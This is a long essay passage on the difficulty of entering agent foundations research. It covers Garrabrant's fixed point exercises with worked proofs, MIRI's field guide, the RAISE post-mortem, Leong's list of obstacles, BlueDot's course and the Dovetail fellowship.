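One commenter thought Demski and Garrabrant were overcomplicating a simple matter. AIXI can't run on any computer, but Marcus Hutter had also designed a computable version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per move. The commenter argued that AIXI-tl could work in any arrangement of agent and environment, including an embedded one.

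Nobody answered this directly, but the longer text contains a reply. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer complaining that an abstract model would be too slow to run, and a theorist answering that nobody meant to run it. They side with the theorist. They object to AIXI because it has to be much bigger than the world it learns about. AIXI-tl is computable but has the same problem. It needs roughly t × 2^l steps for each move, because it tries every program up to l bits long and runs each for up to t steps. If l is only 100, it needs about 10^30 times as long as any program it considers.

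Another reader couldn't see why being embedded should make Bayesian reasoning impossible. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and adjusts them as evidence comes in. The introduction implies that Emmy can't do this, because she can't store even one complete description of her world. The reader replied that a hypothesis can be useful without being perfect, and that Emmy could ask whether some smaller claim was part of the truth.

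The reply was that the next instalment, which had just gone online, was about this. Demski and Garrabrant grant there that a Bayesian can predict quite well even if none of the hypotheses is true. If a reasoner gives a hypothesis a prior probability of one in a thousand, the reasoner's predictions will give the actual course of events at least a thousandth of the probability that the hypothesis gave it, however long the run. But without a true hypothesis, the reasoner loses any guarantee of settling on a sensible view.

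Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second possibility, and each tail halves them. When heads are ten ahead, the odds are 1,024 to 1. In an endless series of fair tosses, heads and tails will each be ten ahead again and again, so the reasoner will keep switching from near certainty in one false hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

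The reader was right that Bayesian reasoning remains useful to an embedded agent, and the introduction overstates the point. Another commenter suggested that the introduction should have said "Solomonoff induction" instead, since plenty of ordinary Bayesian work models only things like the bias of a coin, not the whole world.

Someone else was surprised to find no mention of Judea Pearl, whose book Soares had declined to add to the guide. In Pearl's theory, you work out what an action would do by disconnecting it from its usual causes and setting it directly. Demski and Garrabrant don't discuss Pearl, but they say that an agent like A has to reason about logically impossible things, and that most existing accounts of "what if" can't handle this. Pearl's method also requires someone to know where to disconnect the action, which Emmy finds hard.

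### What a newcomer still lacked

The sequence explains the open problems better than anything MIRI had published before, but it contains no exercises. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the five-and-ten agent takes the ten only by default, then immediately explain what happens if it doesn't, where a textbook might have left the reader to work it out. A reader can therefore finish the sequence feeling strongly that they understood it, with no way to check. Turner had the same worry about his textbooks, but he could at least test his understanding by writing proofs.

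"Embedded Agency" doesn't list its prerequisites. The drawings require very little background, but following the spurious proof in detail takes some logic, and the section on Goodhart's law assumes some statistics. The bibliography lists about fifty works in the order they come up. Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, which is probably what a puzzled beginner needs most, appears between two blog posts on decision theory and isn't marked as the place to start.

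The sequence also gives no advice on how to begin research. A newcomer can find the five-and-ten problem fascinating and have no idea what to try first. In a March 2019 note, MIRI referred readers to other sources for this advice and for exercises.

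## The fixed point exercises and the Alignment Research Field Guide

Two days after posting the long text of "Embedded Agency", Garrabrant began publishing exercises, which that text lacked. *Fixed Point Exercises* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives two answers to people who ask what mathematics to study for agent foundations. One is that he found the introductory class in every subfield helpful, and the later classes much less so. The other is to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems.

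A fixed point of a function f is an input x that f returns unchanged, so f(x) = x. Squaring has two fixed points, 0 and 1, and adding one has none. A fixed point theorem gives conditions under which a function must have a fixed point. Garrabrant thinks his two answers are nearly the same, because these theorems appear all over mathematics. He divides pure mathematics into algebra, analysis, topology, logic and combinatorics, and the exercises include a central theorem from each.

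The full sequence, *Fixed Points*, has three problem sets, on topology, diagonalization and iteration, with 36 numbered exercises in all. A discussion of the main ideas follows, along with four research posts. Sam Eisenstat helped develop the exercises, and participants in a MIRI summer programme tested them.

Garrabrant suggested that a local group could work through the fixed point exercises together, which would give it something to do besides reading papers. People working alone could post questions when they got stuck, or use them as a target while learning introductory mathematics from several subfields. Readers in a hurry could skip to the discussion, look up the theorems and then try some MIRI papers. He also invited people to show off by finding mistakes.

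### Colouring a path

The first topology exercise requires only counting. The reader draws a row of points joined by edges and colours each point blue or green, with blue at the left end and green at the right. The task is to show that an odd number of edges join points of different colours.

Seven points in a row are coloured blue, blue, green, blue, green, green, green. Three of the six edges, the second, third and fourth, join points of different colours. Changing the fourth point to green would leave one such edge, and changing only the sixth to blue would give five.

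The quickest proof is to follow the row from left to right. The colour changes at every two-coloured edge and only there. The row starts blue, so an even number of changes would make the last point blue. It is green, so the number of changes is odd.

One solver proved it by counting the blue ends of edges. The leftmost point is the end of one edge, and every other blue point is the end of two, so the total is odd. A two-coloured edge has one blue end, while the other edges have two or none, so the number of two-coloured edges must also be odd. In the example, counting by point gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 blue ends, and counting by edge gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. This proof is less obvious than the walk, but a similar count also works for triangles.

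Now let f be a continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps) that takes every number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range. Colour x blue if f(x) is greater than x, and green if f(x) is less than x. Any point that gets no colour is a fixed point. If there are no fixed points, 0 is blue, because f(0) can't be below 0, and 1 is green, because f(1) can't be above 1. However many points one marks between 0 and 1, the number of two-coloured edges is odd, so there is at least one such edge.

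For example, let f(x) = 1 − x². If the points are a tenth apart, the colour changes between 0.6, where f gives 0.64, and 0.7, where f gives 0.51. If they are a hundredth apart, it changes between 0.61 and 0.62. The fixed point is about 0.618.

The general result follows from dividing the range more and more finely and choosing a two-coloured edge each time. The edges get shorter, and by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a standard result in analysis, some of them close in on a single point x. Because f is continuous, the blue ends show that f(x) is at least x and the green ends show that it is at most x, so f(x) = x.

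Garrabrant also asks why this fails if the range excludes 0 and 1. Halving maps every number between 0 and 1 to another such number, but the only number it leaves unchanged is 0, which is outside the range.

The next exercises use three colours and a triangle cut into small triangles, and lead to L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a disc to itself has a fixed point. Shapiro (2015) proves the theorem in the same well-known way in *Sperner's Lemma and Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem*, and notes that the method works in any number of dimensions.

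### Agents that predict themselves

An embedded agent has to predict a world that includes its own next action, and the prediction may affect the action. Suppose Emmy, the robot from "Embedded Agency", predicts that she will take her umbrella with probability p. Let f(p) be the probability that she actually takes it after making this prediction. The prediction is accurate only if f(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of f.

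A fixed point may not exist. If Emmy can predict only "yes" or "no", and always does the opposite of what she predicts, she will always be wrong, because negation, the function that swaps true and false, has no fixed point. *Fixed Points and Diagonal Arguments* (2019) connects this fact to Russell's paradox and Turing's halting problem.

Probabilities make the problem easier. If Emmy takes the umbrella with probability 1 − p, she can accurately predict one half. But if she always takes it when p is below one half and always leaves it otherwise, f jumps from 1 to 0 and no prediction is accurate. The last topology exercises build up to Shizuo Kakutani's theorem, which covers functions that can return a whole range of values at such a jump. If any probability is allowed when p is exactly one half, Emmy can predict one half and toss a fair coin to decide.

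MIRI researchers used Kakutani's theorem to construct reflective oracles and Brouwer's theorem for logical induction. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

An agreeable Emmy takes the umbrella whenever she thinks it more likely than not that she will, leaves it whenever she thinks it less likely, and may do anything at one half. She can accurately predict a probability of 0, one half or 1, and the theorem gives her no reason to prefer any of these, even if it is about to rain. The five-and-ten agent has a similar problem. It believes that taking the ten would bring it nothing, and this is true only because it acts on that belief. Garrabrant noted that topological fixed points often seem arbitrary in this way.

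### Diagonalization and iteration

The second set begins with Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. The argument starts with a numbered list of programs, each of which answers yes or no to every whole number. From this list we can define a rule that answers each number n with the opposite of program n's answer to n. If this rule were program 12, its answer to 12 would be the opposite of its own answer to 12. The same contradiction arises at every other position, so the rule can't be on the list.

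nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* presents proofs of Cantor's theorem, the halting theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem as instances of one result by William Lawvere. By that result, if the list contained every possible function, every rule for changing the answers would have a fixed point. Negation has no fixed point, so the list is missing at least one function.

The same trick can produce fixed points. Given a function f, let g be a program that takes a program x, runs x on its own code and applies f to the result, so that g(x) = f(x(x)). Running g on itself gives g(g) = f(g(g)), so g(g) is a fixed point of f.

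Garrabrant asks readers to write a program that prints its own source code, and then one that can print it backwards. Later they prove Löb's theorem from three facts about provability that he supplies. Soares had included diagonalization in the basics because it shows the limits of what machines can do, but his readers had to learn it from a textbook. Writing the programs is a better introduction to self-reference, which can otherwise seem like wordplay.

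One exercise leads almost directly to a research problem. The reader shows that no space X can be mapped continuously onto the whole collection of continuous functions from X to a circle. The proof uses a small rotation as its negation, because it moves every point of the circle. This proof fails for a line segment, where every continuous function from the segment to itself has a fixed point. In one of the research posts, Garrabrant posed the open problem of whether some space X can be mapped continuously onto the collection of continuous functions from X to a segment. He wanted such a space for a model of agents that read one another and respond with a probability.

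The third set, *Iteration Fixed Point Exercises*, covers fixed points that can be found by applying a function repeatedly. For example, the function f(x) = x/2 + 1 halves the distance between any two numbers. Applying it repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approaches its only fixed point, 2. Readers use this idea to prove that gradient descent, the method of repeatedly stepping downhill, converges quickly on certain bowl-shaped functions.

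They also have to find a function that always brings points closer together but has no fixed point. Several solvers chose x + 1/x, for numbers from 1 upwards. It takes 1 to 2 and 2 to 2.5, which halves the gap between them, but it has no fixed point because it always increases x.

### What solvers made of the exercises

Readers posted solutions to all three sets and checked one another's work. In the iteration set, one solver assumed that a function that shrinks distances is continuous, and another reader pointed out this needed a proof. Someone also found a misstated condition in a question, which led to a correction. Soares had lost hours in 2013 because nobody was around to correct small mistakes like these.

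The solvers had very different backgrounds. One proved the triangle result with vector calculus, and another used such advanced methods that they called their own proof "inappropriately highbrow". A third got stuck on the same exercise and asked for pointers. Another reader wanted a hint for the higher-dimensional version, because learning enough geometry to solve it seemed too much of a detour from mathematics useful for AI risk. A solver who finished most of the topology set was delighted with the proof of Brouwer's theorem but doubted that it would help with alignment.

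Garrabrant said at the start that the exercises were not directly connected to AI safety. He expected readers to have little more than a first course in each subject, which is still a lot for someone who has taken none. One reader commented that they used the exercises in place of a textbook list, looking up each unfamiliar theorem to find its subject and an introductory book, but later retracted the comment. Another asked how long a decent programmer with basic algebra and statistics would need, at two hours a day, to understand a technical MIRI paper. Someone replied that this described them at the beginning of the year, and that they could now make their way through logical induction.

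### The iron cube

In March 2019 MIRI (2019) announced the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, a guide for local MIRIx groups and anyone else who wanted to do alignment research. MIRI opens the guide with a little decision theory, advising readers to choose the policy that would do the most good if everyone similar to them followed it. MIRI then asks them to imagine moving a solid iron cube one metre on each side, which weighs about 16,000 pounds. An average person can lift about 100 pounds, so roughly 150 friends should be enough, but only about ten people can fit around the cube.

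MIRI didn't want to be the bottleneck for research on embedded agency, or the authority on how to think about it. It hoped that local groups would let more people work on the problem. The comparison to people moving a cube is slightly odd, since they all have to push the same way, while MIRI wanted the groups to explore different questions.

People had asked MIRI how anyone could do real research in an afternoon, when even a summer internship seemed too short. MIRI replied that someone who can't make progress in five minutes can't in a million years. It thought the question came from seeing research as "study, then contribute". There is always more to study, and nobody can say in advance how much is enough, so people hesitate endlessly or rely too much on existing authorities. They also try to absorb as much information as possible, instead of looking for what they need in order to understand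 something.

MIRI's alternative is for researchers to list questions about whatever seems confusing. Anyone who can't think of a question should assume they know how to solve the whole problem and explain the solution until they get stuck. Researchers then choose the most interesting question and write down everything they think they know about it, without worrying yet about whether it is true. Next, they try to make their claims precise enough to be definitely true or false. They keep looking for the simplest case that still confuses them, and write up any mathematical result properly.

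A group might start with the question "How can an agent predict its own actions?" That is too vague to answer, so they could reduce it to an agent with two actions and a yes-or-no prediction. Somebody would probably soon think of the contrarian, and the group could then state and prove that no prediction of its action is accurate. They might next ask whether probabilities help. This is practice in research, even though the answers are already known, because the group chooses the definitions itself. Garrabrant's exercises don't give this practice, since he has already stated nearly every problem precisely.

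### Transmitters and receivers

MIRI had found that research conversations go better when mostly two people talk at any one time. The "transmitter" tries to convey an idea that may be half-formed or wrong. The "receiver" tries to draw out the details by restating the idea, sketching diagrams and writing it as formally as possible. A receiver who thinks the idea is familiar should look for at least two interpretations and ask a question that distinguishes them.

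The receiver shouldn't attack the idea until it is clear. If the idea has a fatal flaw, the receiver should first help the transmitter find the intuition that led to it. Others in the room listen for misunderstandings and probably say less than a tenth of the words.

This is the closest thing to feedback in MIRI's teaching material, and it doesn't require an expert. Soares had advised people to study with a friend who makes different mistakes, and MIRI explained what such a friend could do.

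Much of the other advice is practical. Founders should start with one or two partners, then invite three to six new people. Groups should spend less than half of their meetings on existing material, and ideally less than a third. They should also buy better food than they think they need.

The organiser of an AI safety meetup in Paris agreed about the food and described a January 2019 session on a paper about training AI systems by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) using human preferences. The guests included an economics PhD student, someone with a computer science PhD and a teenager who had competed in international programming olympiads. None of them could explain the basic structure of a reinforcement learning problem, so they couldn't ask useful questions about the paper.

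Midway through a monologue, the organiser dropped the topic and asked what each guest would do if they were the only alignment researcher left on Earth and could not recruit anyone else. The question came from an interview for MIRI's summer programme. The teenager took the marker and began estimating the probability that other AI researchers would solve the problem anyway. The organiser called it the most interesting discussion of 2019.

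An interesting question clearly got these people thinking when a reading list had not. But it was a different question, one they could discuss without knowing any reinforcement learning, and they still couldn't have discussed the paper.

### Textbooks first or questions first

The best argument for starting with questions is that nobody knows which existing ideas in agent foundations are right. People who read everything first may adopt the assumptions that kept earlier researchers stuck. *In defence of ignorant thinking* says that an approach devised in ignorance probably won't be any good, but it favours some ignorant thinking until people know how best to divide up a subject and what to ask. Alex Turner came to a similar view after studying a long series of textbooks. *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice*, a question posted in December 2019, quotes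 him describing his habit of first staring at a problem while ignoring existing work as much as possible.

The best argument for textbooks is that the later steps of MIRI's own procedure require mathematical skill. The receiver is supposed to write statements in logic and turn informal arguments into proofs. The group studying self-prediction could find the contrarian without any training, but to show that every continuous f has an accurate prediction, it would need a definition of continuity and something like the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem. A student can learn these in a few weeks, though mathematicians took a long time to work them out. Without them, the group might spend months on a solved problem or accept a wrong proof.

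One answer in *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice* takes a sensible middle position. The writer often met people who planned to learn linear algebra, probability, complexity theory, machine learning and deep reinforcement learning before doing any AI safety, and thought this was a mistake. But the writer also thought MIRI was too relaxed about existing research, and wanted people to turn to it sooner.

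Someone with no background can therefore do the first half of what MIRI asks, and will probably learn something from it. The second half requires at least one person in the group who can write a proof. That is a much lower requirement than Helm's 22 subjects, and trying a few of Garrabrant's exercises would be a good way to find out whether anyone meets it.

A researcher who later reviewed the field guide thought its first section was good advice for people who feel they must understand everything before playing with a question. The reviewer's only objection was that it encouraged people to follow their curiosity too freely, when there are ways to check how promising an idea is for alignment. Other readers valued the guide as a manual for running any kind of research group, and one complained that its focus on alignment hid how widely it applied.

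People kept using the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, or at least recommending it. The links collected under it run from 2019 to 2023 and include one for the first meetup of an AI safety group in Berlin. The AI Alignment Forum's *Community* page still listed the guide as a resource seven years after it was published. These are signs of interest, but little evidence of how much research the groups produced.

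MIRI warned that a transmitter and a receiver can agree that something makes sense without understanding it, and relied on others in the room to notice. In a group of beginners, the others may not understand it either.

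## The complaint that newcomers still needed a mentor

In May 2018, six months before Garrabrant published his exercises, a small project called RAISE began publishing a guided course in the mathematics behind agent foundations. Its founder, who started it as a bachelor's student in the Netherlands, knew many clever people who wanted to work on AI safety and thought they lacked good teaching. RAISE planned to offer them a complete online course with diplomas.

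### RAISE and the mountain range

RAISE took its first syllabus from Erik Istre and Trent Fowler, who had built it by 2015 and then abandoned it. In *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* (2018), the RAISE team announced that it had at least twenty weeks of their material, on subjects such as logic, set theory, probability and computability. Each module pointed to textbook passages, nearly all of them free online, and ended with exercises that let readers check whether they already knew the subject.

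The team wanted to "80/20 a bachelor's degree" by teaching 80 per cent of the relevant concepts with 20 per cent of the material. (Helm's list had come to more than a degree.) Anyone who finished was supposed to be ready to understand most of the work in AI safety. A reader asked whether that included research at places like OpenAI and DeepMind, since the track had nothing on machine learning. One of the people behind it replied that machine learning would come later. Their background was in the foundations of mathematics, so MIRI's approach had been the natural place to start.

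One organiser compared learning agent foundations to being handed a map of a whole mountain range and told to reach the top. RAISE would instead mark the easiest trails for people with different skills and backgrounds and make sure they always knew where to go next.

A commenter doubted that RAISE's trails would teach newcomers enough, because they seemed to be aimed only at the background. The commenter said there was already plenty to read on logic, computability and provability, but not much on how to combine them into agent foundations, and no good resources at all on the hard part, "how to figure out what the right question to ask is". In the same discussion, someone guessed that an undergraduate mathematics degree would cover the background anyway, and that people go to graduate school mainly to learn how to do research.

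The objection that newcomers still needed a mentor seems right. Logicians know what someone must learn to understand Löb's theorem and can write a guide to it. Beyond such established material, researchers in agent foundations don't agree on which problems to work on.

### How RAISE ended

The founder's *RAISE post-mortem* describes about two years of work. More than 80 people volunteered to create content, but most of them didn't show up consistently, so RAISE gradually switched to paying people. It could afford about one full-time worker at a fairly low wage and never had more than two months' money in hand. The founder spent nearly all their time on overhead and couldn't review much of what the others wrote. After about a year the team moved to the EA Hotel, which housed people working on projects like this one. There the team grew to the equivalent of four full-time workers, and production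 sped up a great deal.

By then agent foundations was no longer the main subject. *RAISE is launching their MVP* announced regular lessons in two tracks, each of which would take a student one full day a week. The first, lasting about ten weeks, was on inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from how they behave. The second, lasting about four weeks, was on Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems in stages, with people and earlier systems working together to train the next one. The textbook guides continued only semi-regularly.

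A major AI safety research organisation, which the founder doesn't name, and the Long-Term Future Fund then declined to fund RAISE. When the founder asked what version of RAISE they would support, they roughly answered that they liked the vision but the product wasn't coming together. An insider added that the field needed to grow in quality more than in quantity, because it already had a lot of low-quality research. The founder was out of money and tired, and RAISE stopped in June 2019.

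*Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead attributes the closure to a study that RAISE attempted, which found no significant improvement. The founder's post-mortem doesn't mention a study, though RAISE did plan to interview a panel of students about where they got confused. Because we don't know what the study measured or how many people took part, the reported result is weak evidence.

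One explanation was that the organisers seemed to have neither experience of alignment research nor the technical background they were trying to teach, and so taught the obvious things instead of the useful ones. This is too harsh about their mathematical background, since at least one person behind the prerequisites had done research in the foundations of mathematics. Their lack of experience with alignment research was more serious, because someone who has never had to choose a research question in the field will find it hard to teach others how to do so.

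The founder had also badly underestimated the work. As a student assistant, they had watched a professor plan an entire course the day before it started, but that course already had a syllabus and covered a well-understood subject.

In November 2021 RAISE's founder added a note about the newer Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which looked likely to succeed. Its organisers were "simply using existing materials instead of creating their own", and the founder was perplexed that nobody at RAISE had thought of it. RAISE's prerequisites had, though, consisted largely of references to existing textbooks. Those textbooks existed because logic is an old subject, but nobody had written the equivalent for choosing a question in agent foundations, so there was nothing to reuse.

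### Leong's list of obstacles

Chris Leong made the complaint most fully in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* (2022). Leong thought agent foundations was much, much harder to get into than safety research based on machine learning, and gave about a dozen reasons. Leong was undecided about whether agent foundations was important, but was pursuing it anyway because of comparative advantage.

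Several complaints were about the lack of people to learn from or work with. MIRI didn't seem to be running internships or its workshops for computer scientists any more. General AI safety programmes concentrated on machine learning, and some might not be able to judge work like MIRI's. A newcomer could easily meet people interested in machine learning safety at an ordinary effective altruism meetup, but would have trouble finding a collaborator or mentor for agent foundations. One commenter had attended a recent conference session with about twelve tables, each for a different AI safety topic. Almost every table was full, but the agent foundations table had two people.

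Others were about study and work. Someone going into machine learning safety had well-made introductory materials and could take a master's degree and then a PhD, often with a scholarship or a loan. They could work in an ordinary industry job while they built up experience. If they failed at research, they could still use much of what they had learned to earn a good salary, whereas hardly any employer wants knowledge of agent foundations topics such as the Löbian obstacle.

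It was also hard to get credit or criticism for finished work. MIRI was publishing much less. Leong supported this because some results might be dangerous to share, but it left outsiders with less to build on. A machine learning researcher can submit a paper, and if it passes review, people outside the field take it a little more seriously. Posts on the Alignment Forum get upvotes, which depend partly on how popular or accessible a post is, but they don't get the close reading that a good reviewer gives.

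Leong concluded that a newcomer would most likely need enough savings to live on for 3 to 12 months. Three months might be enough for someone who had already read most of the material and made real progress in their spare time, but getting a grant would take another month or two. Garrabrant had told people to talk to someone at MIRI before making this kind of plan, but they could only do so if someone there had time.

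Leong accepted that foundations work ought to be a niche and that some of these problems come with any niche. Leong was also partly wrong to name the *Alignment Newsletter* among the projects that concentrate on machine learning. Its writer replied that it had summarised nearly every substantial thing MIRI had published in recent years. MIRI also had a standing offer of help with summaries. The newsletter contained more machine learning because there was more to summarise.

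### Is the field too young to have apprentices?

The main reply accepted Leong's facts but disagreed about the cause. Its writer, who was also working on how to train researchers, argued that nearly all of these difficulties exist because the field is preparadigmatic. Nobody knows which skills to teach, so there can't be a degree that teaches them or an industry job that requires them. Researchers have no shared standard for judging work, so any credibility from something like a journal would probably be fake. The writer added that most people doing this research think most of the others are going about it all wrong.

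The writer added that MIRI had already tried teaching people in person through internships and workshops, but "the yields just weren't that great", at least for producing new theorists. The writer also argued that newcomers who have to find their own path, learn unfamiliar skills and explain why their results matter are already doing central parts of the job. If newcomers didn't have to do this, the route into the field would stop selecting people who are good at it.

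Leong answered that some of the obstacles instead select for having savings or living in the San Francisco Bay Area. This seems clearly right. A person with a year's savings can keep going for a year even if they have no talent for inventing new concepts, while a talented person without savings can't.

The point about journals is also too strong. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers couldn't say whether MIRI had chosen the right problems, but they noticed loose proofs, missing motivation and awkward notation. A beginner would benefit from feedback on all three. Another commenter on Leong's post, who mainly published academic-style papers, thought the forum was a poor substitute because it rewards people more for criticizing other people's approaches than for building new ones. They advised newcomers against trying to break in by engaging more with MIRI or chasing upvotes.

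The best evidence in the reply is MIRI's disappointing yield from interns and workshop guests. Few of them became theorists even though they could talk to experienced researchers, which counts against the complaint. But the writer gave no figures, and it is hard to know what a good yield would be. MIRI's workshops in 2013 brought in 35 researchers. If just two of them had gone on to work there, the yield would have been only 6 per cent, but the research staff would have tripled from one to three. Soares got his job after attending a workshop.

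A workshop is also much shorter than an apprenticeship. The commenter who counted the people at the tables had urged MIRI to set up something like a PhD, in which newcomers would work under a researcher for years, but found "not much interest". The commenter guessed that this was because MIRI was somewhat anti-academic and believed it already had the smartest people, and because teaching would take too much time and energy. The commenter wanted a long-term, in-person programme of study, scholarships for young people and sabbaticals for established academics. Some academics were already working on closely related mathematics, such as Solomonoff induction and causal inference, sometimes under other names.

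Leong suggested learning from philosophy, which has a similar problem. Philosophy teachers present many incompatible views and hope that some of the reading will inspire the student, even if none of it is correct. The main respondent agreed that training could be better and was worth attempting. It would be difficult because it would have to teach people to build their own paradigms, and the respondent knew of nobody who had done that on a large scale.

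The reply explains well why agent foundations has no degree and no standard textbook, but it doesn't explain why a beginner should have nobody to talk to. If no book can settle whether a definition of "agent" is any good, a beginner depends more on talking with people who have already tried several definitions. A mentor in such a field will pass on their own way of seeing it, which may be wrong. That is a reason for newcomers to have more than one mentor, or to change mentors after a while, rather than to have none.

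A few mentors were available even in early 2022. One commenter had worked with Abram Demski through a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another researcher in the field, was going to mentor at a summer fellowship called PIBBSS. SERI MATS, a new programme that matched newcomers with researchers, hoped to train theorists too, but it wasn't yet accepting public applications.

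### A hundred minutes at BlueDot

The Cambridge course that had impressed RAISE's founder grew out of a reading group on technical papers. A co-founder of BlueDot Impact, which later ran the course, recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* that newcomers would attend, fail to follow the discussion and not come back. The experienced members got tired of explaining the same basic ideas.

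In 2020 the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on the Alignment Forum and talk to researchers. This took up researchers' time and put off people who were afraid of asking a stupid question. The co-founder grants that those who worked everything out from the original sources were likely to make good researchers, but they could have done it faster with a curriculum, and less confident people might never have started. This is a sensible objection to relying on a difficult route to select the right people, since it may select for boldness as much as for ability.

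By early 2023 the course offered agent foundations as an alternative to governance, the default topic for week 7, according to Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* lists seven resources on agent foundations, which take 1 hour and 40 minutes in total. They include an explanation of AIXI, the first "Embedded Agency" post, and introductions to logical decision theory and logical induction. Another five are optional, among them Soares's essay "MIRI's Approach" and a paper on Löb's theorem and cooperation between programs.

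That is about 14 minutes for each resource. A reader of MIRI's research guide might have needed 100 to 200 hours of textbooks just to start on the papers about logical uncertainty. BlueDot's participants could find out that the open problems existed, discuss them with a group and perhaps learn which one they liked, but they couldn't have learned enough to work on any of them.

BlueDot Impact then dropped the unit. In June 2024 it listed agent foundations, with two paragraphs of explanation, among the areas its eight-week course had not covered. The course had mostly dealt with experimental research on current kinds of AI system. BlueDot described agent foundations as "in some ways" the basic science of alignment, and used the same words when it left the subject out again in October.

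A commenter on the co-founder's post was tempted to create a replacement but thought BlueDot's decision quite reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less urgent if powerful AI might arrive soon. The commenter also thought that most people in an introductory course wouldn't get much out of a week on agent foundations, and that it's unpleasant to sit through a class wondering "why was I taught this".

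The commenter's own course would be for people who had been reading about AI safety for months or years. Each week would address one question and have two sessions, one to discuss the readings and one for participants to try out their own ideas on each other. The second session would have given people regular practice at what the textbooks leave out. The co-founder warned that completely open discussion is sometimes less valuable and suggested setting specific questions. The commenter then proposed that participants choose the questions at the end of the first session, so they would have time to look things up.

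The co-founder also recommended preparing the syllabus by asking three to five experts, for half an hour each, what mattered most in agent foundations. The commenter planned to do this before showing them a draft, so that the draft wouldn't influence their answers, and then to ask for detailed criticism of it. The interviews would show newcomers where researchers disagree, even though they wouldn't produce an agreed syllabus. They would take at most two and a half hours of expert time in total, which is less than one beginner might need from a mentor in a month.

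### The argument under Altair's post

By 2025 newcomers had the illustrated sequence, the exercises and the field guide, but people still complained that nobody could explain agent foundations. Altair began *Agent foundations* by admitting that its ideas were "not well-communicated" and asking readers for help. In the longest comment, one reader praised Altair for trying but said the post had left them "deeply unsatisfied", as had virtually every other attempt on LessWrong.

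The critic suspected that agent foundations is hard to explain because it doesn't make sense, in which case a better teacher wouldn't help. The critic didn't blame the writers, whose posts use different styles and arguments.

Much of the comment was about Altair's statement that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant. Altair had argued that the dangerous agents don't exist yet and that current AI models don't show the behaviour in question. The critic replied that researchers can already study humans, who are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and AI models, which anyone can test cheaply. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic asked, why expect it to apply to the first really powerful AI? The critic also asked how closely, if at all, people and AI systems resemble the agents in the theory, and doubted that anyone could find out without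 new data.

Altair replied that the critic had read too much into the word "experiments". In the post it meant work such as training a neural network, which people kept finding it odd that Altair never did. Altair was "constantly fretting" about whether assumptions matched reality, and would look for ways to apply a theory as soon as one made strong claims, but none did yet. Altair had been at it for "three and change years" and wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

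This cleared up part of the disagreement. Altair also stressed that the whole purpose of the work was to reduce the risk from AI. The critic believed this, but said that neither this post nor the others on LessWrong had made the connection clear. Two people talking in person could probably have sorted out what "experiments" meant in a few minutes. They would have been less likely to settle whether the research is worthwhile, because Altair had no finished theory to show.

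Another commenter compared the field to string theory, saying that researchers reason about idealised superintelligent systems that nobody can test. Altair answered that most of the research isn't like that, and that the commenter didn't seem to know how broad it was. Altair added that not knowing this was "perfectly fine", because the field isn't cohesive yet and the existing work isn't "easily understandable". Guides and introductions to the field had been appearing for twelve years by then.

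Someone else offered an example of a prediction. They had expected that a language model, with no extra training, would approximate Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction reasonably well, and apparently it does. They called the connection very loose and were working on a better example. This kind of example would still help a sceptical newcomer, who can understand a prediction and its result without first accepting the whole programme.

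The post did work for at least one reader, who had not believed that people could understand agency without experiments until one passage showed them that armchairs, whiteboards and a lot of paper might be enough. They remained unsure, because agents might be more like the complex systems in which scientists can prove a few neat results but have to simulate or observe most of the behaviour.

### What anyone measured

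Most people who have written about mentoring in AI safety think it helps. In *How to upskill in AI Safety after AGISF*, ojorgensen ranked the ways of continuing after the Cambridge course. Learning in person with a mentor came first, then online with a mentor, in person without one, and online without one. Studying alone came far behind. ojorgensen thought mentors mattered more for conceptual research than for some kinds of engineering, because researchers have to develop taste, but wasn't sure and hadn't taken part in the main mentored programmes. The ranking is a guess, but if it's right, the biggest improvement comes from studying with anyone at all, which is easier to arrange than a mentor.

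Altair's research group, Dovetail, offered mentoring in agent foundations itself on a small scale. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a three-month programme with four fellows, which went well enough for Altair to extend it by four months. Altair turned down applicants who weren't really interested in agent foundations, whose interests weren't close enough to Altair's own, or who knew too little mathematics, as well as some who were too advanced for Altair to help. Altair reports that the main public results were LessWrong posts and a website.

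The fellowship was still running in the winter of 2025–26. On GreaterWrong, a fellow called Vardhan describes studying which agents can be accurately described as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, such as a thermostat that is either on or off. Vardhan wanted to know what behaviour would show that an agent can't be described this way, and had written a short report with definitions, toy examples and a few minor results. The project gave Vardhan practice at turning a vague question into mathematics, which is what RAISE's commenter had said was missing from the textbooks.

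Others were also offering help by then, including Vanessa Kosoy, who mentored newcomers to her own programme, and Iliad, which ran a taught course in 2026. None of this shows how much difference a mentor makes. Altair chose fellows who already had suitable interests and enough mathematics, so they would probably have done better than the average reader of a web page even without a mentor.

A fair test would randomly choose which qualified applicants got a mentor, but with groups as small as Altair's it would show very little. Suppose four of eight applicants got a mentor, and four of the eight later became researchers. If mentoring made no difference, at least three of the four researchers would still have had a mentor in 17 of the 70 possible draws, or about 24 per cent.

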